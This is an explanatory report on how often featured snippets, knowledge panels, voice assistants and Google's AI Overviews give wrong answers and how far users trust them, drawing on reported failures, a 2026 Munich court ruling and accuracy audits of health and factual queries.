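# Trust in Single-Answer AI Assistants: Evidence from Featured Snippets, Knowledge Panels and Zero-Click Search

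## Direct answers, chat assistants and what well-placed trust means

A direct answer is one that a search engine or voice assistant provides in its own response, so the user need not open a web page. Search engines once responded to nearly every query with a ranked list of links and left users to read and compare the pages. Since the early 2010s, they have increasingly placed direct answers above that list, and voice assistants omit the list altogether. A zero-click search is one that ends without the user opening any result.

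Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini go further than search engines' direct answers. They normally give one composed response to each message, without a page of links, boxes and summaries around it. By the time they arrived, researchers had spent years measuring how often the older direct answers are wrong and how readily people believe them. How much of that work applies to chat depends on how similar the two kinds of answer are. They differ most in how much they let users see of where the answer came from and what other answers there might have been.

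### How each kind of answer is made

In May 2012 Google began to show boxes of facts about people, places and things beside its search results. These knowledge panels draw on the Knowledge Graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. For example, Marie Curie and Pierre Curie each have an entry, and a link between the two records their marriage. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* listed Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and the public database Freebase among the sources, and gave the graph's size as 3.5 billion facts. By May 2020 Google counted over 500 billion. Google uses past searches to help decide which facts a panel shows, so the panel on Charles Dickens favours his books and the one on the architect Frank Lloyd Wright favours his buildings.

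According to Google's *About knowledge panels*, a panel may combine data from specialist partners, material from the open web and corrections suggested by the panel's subject, but the user sees only the combined result. The short description usually links to Wikipedia or another source. Most single facts, such as a birth date or a height, have no link, and the panel normally gives only one value for each. Users can still find other websites' versions in the ordinary results, which appear next to the panel on a desktop screen and above and below it on a phone.

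Featured snippets followed in January 2014. Google's software picks one page whose text seems to answer the question and copies a short passage from it into a box above the ordinary results, with a link to the page. The user reads the page's own words and can check their context with one click. Rival answers appear further down the same screen, and Google said in a 2018 account of the format that it does not intend the snippet to be the only source. Still, there is usually only one box, holding what Danny Sullivan, then a journalist covering search, called the "one true answer", and the wording of the question can affect which answer appears. Google acknowledged in the same account that searches asking whether reptiles are good pets and whether they are bad pets produced contradictory snippets, because its systems sometimes favour pages that agree closely with the question.

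Voice assistants replace the results page with one spoken result, however many the service might have found. Apple (2011) introduced Siri with the iPhone 4S in October of that year. Amazon followed in November 2014 with Alexa, the assistant in its Echo speaker. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa*, reported that Alexa could answer basic questions such as how many ounces are in a pound. Software transcribes the spoken question, the assistant's service produces a written reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, point out that listeners also lack the cues people use on a results page, such as rank, brand and date.

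Whether a listener learns the source of an answer depends on the product. Google Home, announced in October 2016, said "according to" and the website's name before reading out a snippet (Search Engine Roundtable, *Listen To How Google Home Quotes Features Snippets*, 2016). Alexa often gave no source. When Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos asked it 1,112 news-related questions in 2019, they could not establish the origin of 60.4% of its responses to the ones it understood.

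An AI Overview is a summary at the top of Google's results that a language model writes from several web pages. *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) announced the rollout to everyone in the United States, which began on 14 May 2024 after a trial with volunteers. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's account of the process. The search engine ranks pages as usual, checks that they fit the query and passes extracts from them to the model. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google's examples are "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The model then writes a response from this material, and the system links to pages that support it.

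A snippet goes wrong when the page is wrong or the passage fits the question badly. An AI overview may contain sentences that appear on no page, so it can go wrong even if every page behind it is right. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledges that the model may misinterpret web content or miss its context. An answer is grounded only if its cited sources state or imply its claims, and finding good pages does not guarantee that.

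The user of an AI Overview sees several sources at once and has to work out which source supports which claim. The ordinary results remain underneath, sometimes with a featured snippet among them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care and found both boxes together in 22% of cases. The two boxes were inconsistent with each other in a third of those cases. A user who read both would have had a hint that something was wrong, which neither box alone could give. Often no overview appears, because Google shows one only when its systems determine that it adds something to the ordinary results, according to the company's *AI features and your website*.

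The visibility of sources also changes from month to month. In November 2026 Google was testing a layout with the source icons at the bottom of the overview instead of the top (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*). A week later the source cards beside the overview, which Google had previously faded out, were fully visible without a click (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*). Meanwhile, the links inside the text had moved down. The first link appeared in the first third of the answer about half the time, compared with more than three quarters of the time a few months earlier (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*). A study of how people use these links therefore covers only one layout, which Google may have replaced by the time the study is published.

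OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chat assistant to reach a mass public, in November 2022. The model behind such an assistant writes its response piece by piece, predicting likely continuations from patterns it learned in a vast body of text. At first, the assistant did not look anything up, so it had no source to show. The AI search engines of 2023 were supposed to differ by drawing on the top search results, but Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reported that there was no easy way to tell how much of a response rested on those results and how much the model had made up from its training. Chat assistants have since acquired web search and can attach links. When they use search, they are close to an AI Overview. When they do not, the response reads much the same but has no links.

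Alternative answers are harder to find in a chat because none are listed below the response. The user can ask again or ask for alternatives, but has to think of doing so. In this respect a chat response is more like a spoken answer from an Echo than like a featured snippet. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search that the company began testing in March 2025, falls somewhere between the two, with one long response and many links. As with the earlier reptile example, Google warned that AI Mode might respond differently to a question about why an iguana is a good pet and one about why it isn't.

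### Trust and reliance

Trust is the expectation that an answer, or a system's answers in general, will be right, while reliance is the act of accepting an answer or acting on it. People often do one without the other. A driver with no time to check may follow spoken directions that she half doubts, and a parent may believe what a snippet says about a rash but still ring the doctor.

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, measured trust and reliance separately. They showed 96 people results pages about medical treatments, with a correct featured snippet, an incorrect one or none. Participants rated how credible each result looked, which measured trust. Before and after seeing the page, they also said whether the treatment helps and how sure they were, and a changed mind was a sign of reliance. Participants tended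 to overestimate the credibility of the snippets, which is a form of overtrust, or believing an answer or a system more than its accuracy warrants.

Overreliance is accepting or acting on a wrong answer, and it can occur without overtrust. A user may correctly believe that a system is right 97 times in 100 and accept each answer because it is very probably right. His trust matches the system's reliability, but he still overrelies on it three times in a hundred. A user who believes the same system is infallible overtrusts it, even during a week when it makes no mistakes.

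Designers sometimes describe their goal as appropriate reliance. In *Google Search*, an entry in its guidance on designing AI products, Microsoft suggests that a notice that "Generative AI is experimental" could foster appropriate reliance by reducing overreliance. But reducing overreliance cannot be the whole goal, because a user who rejected every answer would never overrely and would learn nothing from the answers.

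Two further terms describe how well a person's beliefs match the truth. Calibration is the match between how confident people are in answers and how often those answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Its simplest measure is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones.

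A user can have good calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a system gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and a user is 90% confident in every answer. Her calibration is perfect, but she has no discrimination because she is as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones. Another user is 60% confident in each of the 90 right answers and 40% confident in each of the ten wrong ones. If he accepts only the answers he thinks are more likely right than wrong, he sorts them all correctly. But his calibration is poor, because all the answers he was 60% confident in are right and none of those he was 40% confident in are.

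### Counting false beliefs

None of these measures gives the number that matters most to the person asking, which is how many falsehoods he or she comes away with. That number depends on the system as well as the user:

**false beliefs adopted = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted**

Suppose two people each ask a different system 100 questions. System A answers 90 correctly, and its user accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. System B answers 97 correctly, and its user accepts every answer.

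| Out of 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 97 |
| Right answers the user accepts | 85.5 | 97 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts (false beliefs) | 8 | 3 |

A's user discriminates a little, accepting right answers at a rate 15 percentage points higher than wrong ones, while B's user accepts every answer. B's user still ends up with fewer false beliefs and loses no right answers, whereas A's user rejects four or five. To have as few false beliefs as B's user, A's user would have to reject seven of the ten wrong answers instead of two. A person who accepts every answer does at least as well as A's user with any system that is right 92% of the time or more.

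This calculation counts a wrong film date and a wrong dose of medicine equally, as one false belief each. Acceptance may also rise as accuracy improves, because people may stop checking a system that is seldom wrong, and the errors that remain may be plausible ones that nobody catches. B's user already accepts every answer, so at 97% accuracy they cannot form more than three false beliefs per hundred questions. But the total would return to eight if B's convenience led its user to ask about 270 questions.

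Estimating how often people believe wrong answers requires combining different kinds of study. An audit, in which researchers send many queries to a deployed system and grade the answers, can estimate the share that are wrong, but not whether anybody believed them. Click records show whether real users opened a source, but not why they stopped. Hu and colleagues use the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the user already has the information they needed. In the records, this may look just like a search by someone whom the answer box misled. Surveys record what people think of a system and what they say they do with it, which may not be what they do. Showing that an answer changed a belief requires an experiment, and experiments are the main source for the acceptance rate of wrong answers. But the researchers running an experiment choose the questions and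 decide how often the answer is wrong, so the error rate has to come from elsewhere. Multiplying one study's error rate by another's acceptance rate is safe only if the wrong answers in the experiment are about as easy to spot as those from the live system.

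## Reported failures and what search companies changed

The earliest evidence that direct answers could mislead people came from users and journalists who came across bad ones. Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, was lecturing on the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely. A second student found a featured snippet on his phone and announced that Harding had been a Klansman, as had four other presidents.

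### How the wrong answers arose

The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news*, published in March 2017, traced the source of a snippet saying that Warren Harding had been a member of the Ku Klux Klan. Google had copied it from Trent Online, a Nigerian news site, which had taken the article from a site called iloveblackpeople.net. The article cited only KKK.org, a Klan website, and David Barton, whom The Outline calls a pseudo-historian. Harding's biographers have found no evidence that he joined, and the museum in his former home says the Klan itself made the story up.

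Google's software probably chose such a page over any history of the presidency because few other pages addressed the question. Historians rarely write about which presidents were not in the Klan, so a search for a passage that answers the question will mostly find pages by people who think some were. In 2024 Google used the term "data void" for a topic with little good material. It did not explain the Klan snippet this way, though Shulman came close when he called the question itself poorly conceived.

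In another snippet that spring, users read that Barack Obama was planning a coup, about six weeks after he had left office. This search did return a reliable source, an ABC News story debunking the rumour, but it appeared further down the page. The software still selected the conspiracy theory for the snippet, perhaps because it matched the premise of the question, as with the snippets on pet reptiles. Anyone who asked a Google Home speaker heard the same answer without the ABC story.

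Good pages can also yield wrong answers. In 2012 the journalist Tom Scocca wrote in Slate that recipe writers lie about how long onions take to caramelise, promising five or ten minutes when the real time is closer to 45. In 2017 he found Google answering the question with "about 5 minutes" and linking to his article. It had copied the claim he quoted to refute. Similarly, after the trade site Search Engine Land reported that a 2014 snippet had named Obama as king of the United States, Google began taking the same answer from that report. It was still doing so in March 2017.

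Knowledge panels are less exposed to these problems, and The Outline called them very reliable. But a panel presents as fact whatever is in its database. In May 2018, days before California's primary elections, the panel on the California Republican Party listed Nazism among its ideologies. Google blamed vandalism on Wikipedia, one of its sources. The software had correctly copied a corrupted entry, and readers had little chance of tracing it.

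Within days of the American launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, users posted screenshots of overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Google explained both errors at the end of the month in a post titled *AI Overviews*. Little serious writing existed on how many rocks a person should eat, and the overview cited a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum. Both answers were grounded in web pages, but the model had failed to recognise the jokes. Google added that in a small number of cases the model had misread the language of a page, a different fault that is harder for outsiders to spot.

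### "One true answer"

Danny Sullivan, the journalist who coined the phrase "one true answer", thought such explanations missed the main problem. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s “One True Answer” problem* (2017), he conceded that bad pages would turn up in search results whatever Google did. But readers can choose among the pages in a list of ten, and when Google moves a bad page into a box above the others, it endorses that page. On this view, the main problem is the promotion itself, and better ranking would only make the failures rarer.

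Sullivan suggested that Google stop showing snippets for typed searches, which might push people to compare the ten results. A smart speaker has to give one answer, so for these devices he proposed vetting the sites or introducing the reply as a best guess instead of just saying "according to". He recognized that vetting would not catch everything. Slate would pass any reasonable check, yet Google had used a Slate opinion piece to tell users that Donald Trump was paranoid and mentally ill.

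The argument for keeping the boxes is that many were correct and useful. In 2017, when asked whether vaccines cause autism, Google answered with a plain no. Promoting that answer helps for the same reason that promoting the Klan answer hurts. Sullivan himself liked asking Google Home, with the fridge open, whether his guinea pig could eat a grape. He found that Amazon's Echo, which drew on databases and vetted sources, made fewer bad mistakes but could answer far fewer questions. He expected Google to accept occasional bad publicity so that it could keep answering more questions than the Echo. Google kept the single box, although it later tried search features that showed more than one answer.

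Google apologized in its reply to Sullivan and explained the process. It said that snippets were matched to queries automatically, that their content came from third-party sites, and that it removed those that broke its policies once it heard of them. It sent The Outline much the same statement and pointed to the feedback button under each snippet. This explanation did not address Sullivan's objection, which was to Google's choice of the page rather than to who had written it.

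The feedback button may sometimes have worked, since some bad snippets disappeared. One about the food additive MSG, taken from a conspiracy site, was gone within five days of a reporter noticing it. After an article in the Guardian, Google manually removed a snippet that answered yes to "Are women evil?" But Sullivan doubted that users would report the worst cases. People who ask whether Obama is planning a coup may welcome a snippet that says he is, and people who would object seldom run that search. Google hired Sullivan as its public liaison for search later in 2017.

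### The changes of 2022 and 2024

Removing individual snippets doesn't prevent errors on other questions. Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* described changes meant to catch whole classes of error, which Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search, announced in August 2022. Before showing a snippet, Google's software would check whether several high-quality sources agreed on the fact in it. This should stop claims like the one about the presidents, which no reputable source supports. It would help less with the claim about onions, because Scocca's complaint was that respected recipes agreed on the wrong cooking time.

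A second change dealt with questions that assume something false, such as Google's example, "when did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". The old system gave the correct date and manner of Lincoln's death without correcting the claim about Snoopy. Checking sources against each other cannot catch this error, since every source agrees on the date. Google instead trained its software to recognise false premises and withhold the snippet. Nayak said that this had cut the number of snippets in such cases by 40%, which would leave about 60% in place. The figure does not show how many sensible questions also lost a useful snippet.

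Gizmodo found a case that neither change had fixed. In response to a query about whether you can remove a tick with your teeth, Google showed advice from the Centers for Disease Control to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The advice is sound and other medical sources would confirm it, but the agency was giving instructions for tweezers. Google also extended its content advisories, which appear when its systems have low confidence in the overall quality of the results and at least warn users of a possible data void.

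Google's 2024 repairs to AI Overviews also governed when an overview appears and which pages feed it. Google said it had improved its detection of nonsensical questions so that they would no longer trigger an overview, and had limited the use of satire. It also restricted material from forums and other user-written pages where that might produce misleading advice, and tightened the conditions for showing overviews on health and on queries where they had not proved helpful. None of the steps Google listed dealt with the model misreading a page, a risk the company still acknowledged a year later.

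### The Munich ruling

A failure of that sort reached a German court in 2026. On 20 January, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested for the company. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a similar text. Together, the two overviews contained claims that the company lured customers into subscription traps and billed them after phone calls that never took place, along with advice on what to do about it. The model had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which mentioned neither company.

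The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later the overview was much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The text eventually changed, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

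In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), the Regional Court of Munich I barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling is an interim injunction, so the publishers only had to make their case credible, largely through a sworn statement, rather than prove it at a full trial. They lost on two points because they had offered nothing to disprove an alleged link to a debt collector, and because another statement they objected to appeared in neither overview.

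Google's defence resembled its answer to Sullivan nine years earlier. It argued that it ran a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. Under German law, it said, a search engine is liable for such content only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. It also said the links showed users that the summary drew on other sites. At the hearing, Google's lawyers added that users could check those links and knew they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly.

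The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, mainly because it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The model had also reworded the material and organized it under its own headings. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anyone. The court also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked sites had never made the accusations.

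The court held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German press law already applies this rule to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and the court treated readers of an overview the same way. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the court presumed, without measuring how many people click the links, that ordinary users generally had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

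*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal the German ruling. A spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way overviews display web content. The ruling was not yet final, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

Other German courts may not follow Munich. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a trademark claim over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes (LG Berlin II, 2026). It found that the search engine's operator does not steer the content of these summaries and only provides the technical means of presenting what others have written. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), thinks this view is arguably closer to how AI search works in practice. The two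 outcomes are compatible, because the trademark claim depended on whether the company used the brand in its own commercial communication and because the perfume summaries reflected what the linked sites said, but the courts' views of who controls the text are much harder to reconcile. An earlier Frankfurt decision, from September 2025, settled little. According to the trade publication PPC Land, that court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but found that the one before it was not false.

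### How much such cases can prove

Individual cases explain how errors happen, but not how often. Sullivan's figures for 2017, five billion searches a day with snippets on 15% of them, imply about 750 million snippets a day. Press coverage might have looked the same whether one in a million of these was wrong (750 a day) or one in ten (75 million a day), because even 750 would have given journalists plenty of examples.

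Google said in 2024 that it had found content-policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. That figure does not measure accuracy, because an overview can give the wrong date or dose without violating a content policy. Estimating the error rate requires an audit with questions chosen before anyone has seen the answers.

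The reported cases are also unusual. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* quotes Google's head of search, Liz Reid, as saying that before the screenshots spread, practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat. People looking for absurd answers will find them, and few readers are likely to act on them. Plausible errors give people no reason to take a screenshot. The Munich publishers had their own name to protect. The student with the phone apparently believed what he read about Harding, and the mistake came to light because he read it aloud to a historian.

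## Audits of how often direct answers are wrong

Auditors of direct answers must decide which questions to ask and what counts as a wrong answer. Early auditors made these choices so differently that readers can learn little from their figures about whether direct answers improved over the years.

### Snippets, panels and voice assistants

*Searching for Representation* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) examined what Californians find when they use Google to learn who represents them in Congress. About 10% of the top results were likely to mislead them, and 70% of those misleading results appeared in featured snippets. Snippets were therefore more likely to mislead than links, unless they made up at least 70% of the top results. "Likely to mislead" is a broader test than "false", and it suits this kind of search because a snippet can accurately describe a member of Congress who doesn't represent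 the person searching.

In *Dr. Google Will See You Now*, Scull (2020) examined the sources of the knowledge panels and snippets that Google showed for the ten most common health searches of 2018, and found that the sources varied in quality. She did not report an error rate, and good sources would not guarantee a low one. Google can take a wrong answer from a sound article, as it did with Tom Scocca's article on caramelizing onions.

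Sarah Presch, a director at the search-marketing firm Dragon Metrics, found that Google could also take opposite answers from the same article. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds* describes her search for "link between coffee and hypertension", which returned a Mayo Clinic passage saying that caffeine can cause spikes in blood pressure. When she put "no" in front of the same words, the snippet came from the same article but said that caffeine has no long-term effect. Both passages may well be true, since a rise in blood pressure can be temporary, but each search showed only the passage that matched its wording. Presch found similar pairs on politics and current events. Google replied that users can find other views by scrolling down. Search Engine Journal does not report how many searches she tried, so her examples show that this happens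 but not how often.

In 2018 the investment firm Loup Ventures put the same 800 questions to four voice assistants on smartphones for its *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test*. Google Assistant answered 86% correctly, Siri 79%, Alexa 61% and Microsoft's Cortana 52%. A year later Google Assistant scored 92.9%, Siri 83.1% and Alexa 79.8%, according to ETCentric's *Google Assistant Wins Top Spot in Loup Ventures IQ Test* (2019). The questions included commands, such as setting a reminder or ordering paper towels, so the scores partly measure how well each assistant worked with other apps. On requests for information alone, Google Assistant got 93% right in 2018. Loup Ventures attributed Google Assistant's lead largely to featured snippets, which it could read aloud where a rival might offer a list of links.

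In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected error rates from several tests of this kind: about 13% for Google Assistant, 22% for Alexa, 30% for Siri and 48% for Cortana. They warn that the rates vary between studies. Alexa's, for instance, was 39% in the 2018 Loup Ventures test.

Medical questions produced much worse results. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 people problems to solve by asking Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words. In one problem, the participant had a headache, a nut allergy and asthma, was taking a blood thinner, and wanted to know what to take. Participants reached a decision in only 168 of 394 tasks. A doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst outcome each decision could lead to. They found that 49 of the 168 decisions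 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death.

These failures involve both the person and the assistant. Bickmore and colleagues traced the causes of 44 harmful cases. In six, the assistant gave wrong information even though the question was complete and correct. In another seven, it gave only part of the information, and the participant acted on that. Other participants ignored a warning, or left out an important detail when they rephrased a question the assistant had failed to handle. An auditor who reads out scripted questions and marks the replies would miss many of these cases.

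### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu and colleagues asked Google their 1,508 questions on 8 and 9 April 2025. They started with 10.4 million real Bing queries, kept those that mentioned babies or pregnancy, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, such as those about baby carrots or Baby Yoda. They then sampled up to a hundred questions of each type (such as yes-or-no, "how to" and "when") on each topic, for a total of 1,037. The other 471 were three versions each of 157 yes-or-no questions, for example whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe.

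Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the questions and a featured snippet for 32.5%. Hu and colleagues graded almost everything by hand, but not whether each answer was medically correct. Their best evidence of error is indirect and comes from the 322 results pages that showed both boxes. If the two contradict each other, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, though both may be wrong even when they agree.

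The answers in the two boxes differed on 32.3% of these pages, but they flatly contradicted each other on only 1.8%, or about six pages. On one, the overview described feta as potentially dangerous in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among the safe cheeses. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage. On 18.7% of the pages the boxes gave different numbers, and on the remaining 11.8% they differed in some other way, such as how serious they made a risk sound. The coders counted some mild mismatches, such as one where the overview gave around six months as the age when babies can start cereal and the snippet gave seven or eight months as the age by which they can eat it, although a parent could follow both.

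Google highlights part of the text in most of these boxes. When the coders compared only the highlighted parts, the rate of disagreement rose to 40.7%, so people who skim are more likely to see conflicting advice than people who read everything. The type of question mattered even more, and for questions beginning with "when", the two full answers gave conflicting numbers 57.4% of the time.

Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised the reader to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this concerning but acknowledge there is no agreed standard for which answers need such advice. A parent asking how long baby acne lasts, for example, may not need a doctor. Overviews included explicit advice more often for questions about safety (13% to 21%, depending on the wording) than for other types of question (at most 9%).

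The researchers also tested for confirmation bias, here meaning that the tone of the answer tends to follow the tone of the question. For 118 of the 157 yes-or-no questions, all three versions produced an overview, and coders marked each overview as positive, neutral or negative about the food, drug or habit. The researchers found no statistically significant association between the tone of the question and that of the answer (p = 0.08), but the p-value is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that they could have missed a modest effect. The result doesn't contradict Presch, because she studied snippets. Only eight questions produced a snippet in all three versions, too few for Hu and colleagues to analyse.

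They also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and the hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Google's filter was therefore removing some bad answers, so an audit of what users see measures the model and the filter together.

### The SimpleQA test

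The best-known accuracy figures for Google's AI Overviews come from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested the feature at the request of The New York Times. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, gives the results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled for testing language models. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3, so the number of wrong answers fell from about 650 to about 390.

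Most of the errors the newspaper describes are plausible mistakes that nobody would post as a joke. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year is 1986. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it replied that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him.

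A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The first objection matters more as accuracy improves. If the answer key were wrong on 3% of the questions and Google answered all of those correctly, a third of the 9% that Oumi counted as errors in February would be correct answers. Mistakes in the answer key could not easily explain the improvement since October, though, because Oumi used the same questions both times.

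The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed during screening, so it is harder than a random set of factual questions. OpenAI also designed it for models without internet access, whereas AI Overviews can look things up. Ordinary searches may be harder in another way, since many of them, such as what to do about a headache while taking a blood thinner, have no single short answer.

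Oumi checked the answers with its own AI system, which can also make mistakes. Comparing a date with an answer key is fairly easy for a model, so such mistakes are probably a bigger problem for Oumi's other main finding, that over half of the correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The newspaper combined Oumi's result with Google's volume of more than five trillion searches a year and reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and if 10% of them produced a wrong answer, that would be 57 million wrong answers an hour. The estimate assumes that every search shows an AI Overview and that people's searches are as hard as the test questions.

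The first assumption is false. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 queries from Google's list of trending searches in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% showed an overview. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Trending searches are not typical either. Half of these were about sport, and the list contains few everyday questions like those Hu and colleagues used, 84% of which showed an overview. The share for all searches is probably between 13.7% and 84%.

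Nobody knows the error rate on ordinary searches, so the 2% in this table only illustrates what would follow if those searches were much easier than SimpleQA questions.

| Wrong overviews per hour | If 10% are wrong | If 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every search shows an overview | 57 million | 11 million |
| 13.7% of searches show one | 7.8 million | 1.6 million |

Google would have to show overviews on 35% of all searches for a 10% error rate to produce even 20 million wrong ones an hour, so "millions" is a safer estimate than "tens of millions". Both estimates include wrong answers that Google displays but the user scrolls past or does not believe.

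### Conspiracy theories and medical advice

Two other 2026 audits covered subjects where a wrong answer is harder to define than it is for dates. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, summarises their study in the journal *Media International Australia*. For a week in January 2026, they collected Google's results on two conspiracy theories. One holds that aircraft trails, or "chemtrails", are part of a weather-modification programme. The other holds that 15-minute cities, a model of urban planning, are a global elite's scheme to monitor and control residents. The researchers compared general searches on each topic with searches phrased as a believer might phrase them, such as "15 minute city segregation".

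The wording of the search made a notable difference to the overviews, especially on lesser-known claims. Most overviews for believers' searches rejected the theory, but often they only called it misinformation and gave no reasons. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The results on chemtrails were better. Researchers had criticised Google in 2015 for giving prominence to that theory, and the company had demoted the pages concerned. Kasianenko and colleagues conclude that Google can build such guardrails but has not yet done so for newer theories.

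This may explain why Hu and colleagues found no clear effect of wording. Doctors have written a lot about what is safe in pregnancy, so a slanted question still leads to pages that give the standard advice. But a search that uses the terms of a new conspiracy theory will mostly match pages by people who believe it, as the searches about presidents in the Klan did in 2017.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, carried out a much larger audit of health answers in September 2026. They searched Google with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and 96.4% produced an AI Overview. For each HealthBench question, physicians have written a list of points a good answer should make and, in many cases, claims it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked the overviews against these lists. On a sample of 3,000 examples that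 physicians had also graded, the model agreed with the physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points and lost most of the rest for leaving things out, so the score does not mean that 62% of them were wrong. On the criteria for accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and false statements for 11%. Some omissions were almost inevitable, since the average overview had 283 words and the typical list of criteria had twelve items, written with somewhat longer answers in mind. But omitting a warning about a drug interaction can be as dangerous as making a false statement.

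For 2,065 questions, physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The most worrying result is that the overviews made at least one such claim on 22.2% of these questions. The rate for health searches in general is probably lower, because the physicians had picked out mistakes that they expected. On 413 questions about emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews told the user to seek care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

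### Why the rates are hard to compare

The 91% score for AI Overviews cannot be compared directly with Google Assistant's 92.9% in 2019, because audits differ in how hard their questions are and how strictly they grade the answers. Google Assistant's own scores vary widely for this reason. It answered 93% of Loup Ventures' informational questions correctly in 2018, but scored 76.7% in *Evaluating Voice Assistants' Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination in Portuguese*. In *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression*, it gave clinically appropriate advice on three of 14 questions, or 21%.

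Scores vary widely with question difficulty, even within one audit. Agnoli and colleagues sorted their questions by the number of items on the physicians' lists. Google's overviews earned 76.7% of the points for accuracy and completeness on questions with two or three items and 35.7% on those with eight or more, so an auditor could double the score by choosing simpler questions.

Another complication is that some systems decline to answer more often than others. In the Portuguese study, Siri and Samsung's assistant Bixby had similar accuracy scores, but Siri found an answer to only a third of the questions while Bixby always found one. Subtracting the correct answers from all the answers that each assistant found shows how different they were:

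| Share of all questions | Answered | Correct | Wrong or irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Siri | 33% | 27% | 6% |
| Alexa | 60% | 23% | 37% |
| Bixby | 100% | 23% | 77% |

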